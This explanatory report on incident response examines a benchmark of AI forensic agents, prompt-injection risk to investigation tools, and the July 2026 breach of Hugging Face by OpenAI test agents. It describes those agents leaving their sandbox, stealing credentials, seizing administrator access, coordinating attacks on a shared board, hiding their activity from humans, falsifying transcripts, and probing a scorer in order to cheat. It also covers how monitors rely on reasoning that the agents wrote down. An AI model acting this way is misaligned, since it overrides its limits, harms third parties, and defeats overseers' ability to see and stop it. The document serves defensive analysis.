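Much of this work is slow searching through files, which seems well suited to an AI agent. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested 23 language models on the work that follows an intrusion. The researchers built ten cloud computers and compromised each with a real attack over a network, choosing attacks that resembled the mix of problems on 372 compromised cloud computers. Most of the attacks began with a known software flaw or a weak setting, such as a service with no password.

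Each model used the same agent software, OpenCode, and received a read-only copy of the computer's disk, the alerts from a security product, and the results of scans for known flaws and unsafe settings. It then had to write reports on the intrusion, the flaws and the settings, as well as a plan for repairing the computer. Security experts had divided the correct answers into 280 checkpoints. Three other language models independently judged whether each report identified the problem and whether the plan dealt with it.

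No model detected everything that needed repair and planned all the repairs on any of the ten computers. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4 per cent across detection and planning. Every model did better at detection than at planning, and for GPT-5.5 the gap reached 34.7 percentage points. The agents tended to propose the obvious first repair and leave out the rest.

| Average across models | Score |
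|---|---|
| Detecting the intruder's files, processes and similar traces | 75.4% |
| Detecting what the intruder left behind to keep access | 58.8% |
| Planning repairs to unsafe settings (the best planning score) | 55.3% |
| Planning, for the quality of investigation and response (the worst) | 31.8% |

The agents reliably found problems that the alerts had pointed to, but often failed to search the disk for anything the alerts had missed. A team that gives an agent the alerts and asks what happened is therefore likely to get a good account of what the security product detected, but the account may leave out what the product missed. This is a serious weakness for containment, because a missed startup command can let the intruder back in after everyone believes the incident is over.

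The test results don't transfer directly to the example firm. Wang and colleagues used ordinary intrusions, many of which ended with software that mines cryptocurrency, and none of the computers had a compromised AI assistant with a poisoned memory. The models wrote repair plans but didn't carry them out. Language models also did the judging, although using three reduces the influence of any one judge. Newer models may score higher, but an incident that works through an assistant produces fewer conventional alerts than these intrusions did, so an agent that depends on alerts would have less information to start from.

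The firm can partly compensate by giving the agent a list of the places where an attack can persist and requiring it to report what it found in each, with the supporting record. A person should then check the places where the agent found nothing. No one has tested whether such a list would raise the scores.

AI may help sooner with assembling the records. Elastic found that two-thirds of security operations centres spend a full day each week combining data from separate tools. John Harmon of Elastic argues in MeriTalk that AI agents could do this and help with triage and response while people oversee the critical decisions. Elastic has a commercial interest because it sells security software, but collecting records is a sensible place to start, since an error there is easier to notice and correct than a mistaken shutdown.

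### Evidence that can mislead the investigator's assistant

The investigator's AI tool has the same weakness as a model that judges skills, because it has to read hostile text such as message 8809. An instruction meant for the mail assistant might accidentally affect the tool too, and a careful attacker could add a second instruction aimed at the tool itself. The tool might then leave the message out of its timeline or describe it as harmless. If it also had the analyst's credentials, it could do much more damage by acting with the analyst's access.

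The Coalition for Secure AI warns that AI forensic tools can become targets, as older forensic tools have, and suggests running them in isolated environments. At the example firm, the tool should work on a copy of the evidence, with no internet access, no credentials and no ability to change anything. If an investigating agent could also revoke tokens or delete files, an attacker's text could trigger those actions. The tool should only recommend such actions, and an analyst should check the original entries before acting on a recommendation.

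Isolation prevents the tool from doing damage but doesn't make its conclusions correct. Some checks don't depend on the model. If 14 messages go in, ordinary software can require 14 separate verdicts and reject a report with only 13. It can also pass each message to the model in a fresh session, so that no message can influence the verdict on another. A hostile message might still cause the model to label it harmless, so an analyst should read every message that came from outside the firm shortly before the assistant deviated from its task. In this case there may be only a handful.

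## How responders handled the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the agents wrote to one another. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

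The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but both kinds of isolation failed. In the October guidance's terms, this was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face.

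### The timeline

OpenAI gives most of these dates and times in its technical report. All times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened | Who noticed, and from what | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet and leave one another messages | An OpenAI team saw an agent doing both | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool alerted responders, who traced the scan to ExploitGym | They let the run continue |
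| 5 July | Agents' activity has knocked out a shared internal service | An alert led responders to find that agents had administrator access | 8 days after the first alert; about 5½ hours to rebuild the service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI mentions no alert | 47 hours after the rebuild |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by linking signals in its security telemetry | About 58 hours from the first leaked secrets to the last recovered action |
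| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Its source is still unknown | 3 days after the last recovered action |
| 19 July | Agents take over parts of OpenAI's research systems | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 | OpenAI began stopping the tests 5 hours 34 minutes later |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and begins containment | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored | 4 days after the disclosure |
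| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly | | 1 day after the connection |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | | 5 days after the connection |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports | | 37 days after the connection |

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals from Hugging Face's own reconstruction, released on 27 July. Of about 17,600 recovered actions, the agents took 7,677 on Saturday 11 July, the day they first ran commands on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines that run applications together).

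### The warnings OpenAI had

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the warnings OpenAI missed before the attack. OpenAI accepts that some of these warnings could have triggered an earlier response.

The clearest warning came on 27 June, when responders traced an alert to the right test and found that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, even though the agents were exceeding their limits.

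OpenAI's responders did much better on 5 July, when they took the compromised service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they closed the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered, although an internal team had seen it in May and responders had found it again in June. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

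Rebuilding the service could not undo what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained its research model during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet through the service. On 8 July, agents running that model found another way to leave messages. A responder should therefore ask whether the model was in training during the incident, because if it was, rebuilding the software may not be enough.

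Another warning sign was that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they worked. A monitoring team could reasonably watch agents more closely once they have spent a long time on a task that no model has solved.

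### What Hugging Face's responders faced

Like human attackers, the intruder stole credentials, gained wider privileges and moved from one system to another. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, it also rebuilt its access whenever the defenders closed a path. But Hugging Face recognised from the volume and pattern of activity that the attack was automated. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company didn't know who was running the system or which model it used. It reported the attack to the police, as it would a criminal intrusion.

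Hugging Face detected the attack with a language model that sorts security alerts and links related ones, but its staff were slower to hear about it. SANS says the alerts came in over a weekend at the wrong severity and did not page anyone on call. Both accounts can be true, since software can find the right signals and still give them too low a priority to page anyone. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

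The responders then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoy activity. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. The company says this let it do in hours what would usually take days, and kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. It doesn't name the providers, and says the experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

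Part of the evidence came from a server outside Hugging Face that the agents had taken over and used as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that server, then matched them with its own records. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary of its later technical timeline, which describes this work. Few victims will recover an attacker's logs, and a firm that had only its own would probably have reconstructed much less.

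The disclosure of 16 July described the general course of the attack accurately but was incomplete, and a company that discloses within days should expect to correct its account. The disclosure mentioned access to some internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories and changed a private repository, though the change never reached a released product. By then Hugging Face had established that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test.

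Hugging Face also closed the flaws, replaced credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. According to SANS, it rebuilt a third of the environment. SANS also published a comment by someone who worked on a post-mortem of the incident, who prefers rebuilding from clean copies to reconstructing the attacker's path when an AI attacker may have unintentionally produced false evidence. That is sensible advice for restoring service, but investigators still need the path to find out what the intruder took.

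### How the companies discovered they had the same incident

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither side yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Two days later, agents from a different internal model attacked OpenAI's own research systems, using key material that the earlier agents had left in storage. While investigating, OpenAI found an outside account where agents had been keeping files that contained Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which recounts OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server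 and the same outside account in its own investigation.

These matches are strong evidence because they come from records that two companies kept separately. The companies might have found the connection sooner if they had exchanged server names and accounts on 17 July, provided Hugging Face had the server name by then. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face discovered it. It would have been too late to stop the break-in, but OpenAI could have shut down the tests before the attack on its own systems on 19 July. A firm that contacts the victim of an attack should therefore ask what technical traces to search for, as well as whether its own data are safe.

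OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it suspected the connection. That was much faster than its notice to Services Australia, which came about 12 weeks after the breach.

### What METR found, and the limits of its evidence

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

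Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It also reports that none of the agents told the humans, so a firm running many agents can't count on one of them to report the others.

Hugging Face and OpenAI describe the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to generate the answers that would count as success, but they assumed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI hadn't built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

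METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why the agents kept going after they had the answers. It also rests on messages between agents and the work they then did, which is better evidence than one agent's written reasoning. But knowing the motive wouldn't have let Hugging Face narrow its search much, because to reach test material, the agents also took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

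The researchers are open about the limits of their evidence:

- They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, too many and too long to read in full. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call often unreliable.
- Their data left out a small part of the communication and activity connected with the attack.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers say that, except where they note it, the removals didn't affect their conclusions.
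- They took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 of free access to its models. They also say they were conscious that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions.
- They didn't examine OpenAI's response or check its technical report, so their work can't confirm OpenAI's account of what its staff saw and when.

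The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the researchers found small passages where the command shown was not the command that had run. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true if the researchers' transcripts were different records from those logs, but neither report settles this. Investigators should compare an agent's transcript with records made by the systems it acted on, as Hugging Face did.

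METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these researchers to have access to the models and training data. That access would help them investigate what the model learned in training, a question on which only OpenAI has published evidence.

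### The SANS readiness questions

The nine questions in the SANS readiness checklist come from this incident. On the checklist page, SANS says it used a publicly disclosed incident of July 2026 and the affected company's debrief for security leaders, but it doesn't name the company. SANS's *What to Do When AI Breaks Its Own Rules* names Hugging Face and directs readers to the self-assessment.

| What SANS asks | What happened in July |
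|---|---|
| Would a slow attack that began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday get someone paged within the hour? | Nobody at Hugging Face was paged over the weekend |
| How long would it take to build one reliable timeline from a flood of evidence? | The first analysis took hours; the full timeline came out two weeks after the attack |
| What has a randomly chosen service account done in 90 days, and what can it reach? | Agents used stolen service-account tokens to spread |
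| How long would it take to replace every credential, and when did you last do it? | Hugging Face replaced the affected ones and began a wider replacement |
| Could you switch models if your provider refused to analyse the evidence? | Hugging Face had to switch during the investigation |
| Do the limits on your agents' privileges actually hold? | They failed at OpenAI |
| Can you prove that nobody altered your software, or only say you found no sign of it? | Hugging Face verified its published packages, but reported only "no evidence" of tampering with public models |
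| Does your plan cover a vendor's internal test that breaches your systems? | The test belonged to a customer, so the question should cover customers too |
| Have you rehearsed two serious incidents in one week? | OpenAI was handling an attack on its own systems when it found the connection |

SANS sells training and maps its courses to the answers, but most of the questions are still useful because a team can test its answers by timing itself or running a search.

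SANS suggests that most organisations rent access to a suitable model in advance instead of buying hardware. Renting is cheaper and may solve the problem of refusals, but stolen credentials and attack data would leave the firm, which Hugging Face was glad to avoid. A small firm could remove live credentials before sending anything. It should also test the backup model on old attack samples before an incident, and evaluate it for hidden behaviour. Hugging Face acknowledged that it hadn't yet evaluated its own backup for hidden behaviour.

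### Which practices would have changed the outcome

| Practice | Did the companies follow it? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an agent that exceeds its limits until someone has explained why | OpenAI didn't on 27 June | Could have prevented the break-in |
| Confirm that containment works before restarting | OpenAI closed the known routes, but the agents soon got out again | Could have prevented the break-in, if the tests had found the remaining routes |
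| Page someone when linked alerts suggest an attack | Hugging Face didn't | Could have shortened the break-in |
| Place decoy files and credentials | Hugging Face had none | Might have revealed the agents sooner |
| Preserve evidence and revoke credentials | Both companies did | Limited further access and revealed the connection |
| Have a model ready for investigation | Hugging Face arranged one during the incident | Would have saved time afterwards, but not stopped the agents |

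OpenAI's decision on 27 June probably mattered most, because the break-in was still two weeks away and responders already knew which test was involved. Pausing the tests until someone had explained the message board would have brought the board to the attention of the people who later restarted the tests without knowing about it. Stopping only that run might not have been enough, because OpenAI could have started another with the same faults. The US agencies' practices came out only in October, so OpenAI wasn't ignoring them, but stopping a system that is attacking its own network was ordinary good practice well before then.

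Paging someone early seems the change by Hugging Face most likely to have limited the break-in. The agents took 13 hours to gain control of several clusters, so a person alerted within an hour of the first command on 11 July would have had most of that time to respond. This assumes the early signals were strong enough to justify a page, which the published accounts don't establish.

The value of decoys is less certain. SANS says an automated attacker searches so quickly and indiscriminately that it would trigger one within the first hour, and reports that Hugging Face's team wished it had used them. But Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent seemed to be mapping what it could do and was behaving somewhat cautiously. Decoys cost little, so they are worth having even if the first-hour estimate is too optimistic.

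It is also hard to judge how well Hugging Face's containment worked. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but the number of recovered agent actions had already fallen by half the day before. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't determine. Responders could not count on a similar drop in an attack by a criminal group, which would not stop because a test was over.

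The case involved unusually capable agents with reduced safeguards, and a victim with the staff and hardware to run its own large model. A typical firm may face weaker attackers and have far fewer resources to respond. A single incident is also not enough to estimate how often such attacks happen, or to judge whether a practice that might have helped here would do more good than harm elsewhere. For example, pausing every run after an odd network scan could interrupt a lot of harmless work.

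### OpenAI's pauses and new monitoring

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and cut off most of its research environment's internet access. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped training and using the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too.

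OpenAI's main change to monitoring was to extend its checks on models' written reasoning to the training and evaluation of its leading models. It had mostly monitored this reasoning when its staff used coding agents, and now aims to cover every job in which a model has tools. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

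That last rule addresses the failure of 27 June. Responders then had a real alert and roughly understood its cause, so the rule would have required them to pause the run. On 19 July, it would have required a pause by about 13:00, an hour after the alert. Pausing then could have prevented two later actions by the agents. By 14:43 they had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool itself, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account.

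OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying what the agents had done, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The monitors also depend on models writing down their intentions. The July agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the scorer, but a later model might not. OpenAI is therefore right to add sensors on its machines, decoys, and alerts on network and account activity, which don't depend on the model's written reasoning.

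In August, OpenAI was still building two parts of the plan: software to end a run if nobody answers a page, and tools to stop every run of a particular test across the company. Until those work, the new system depends on someone answering the page and being willing to stop the run. The fairest measure of the system in later incidents is how long agents keep acting after the first alert. On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping them.
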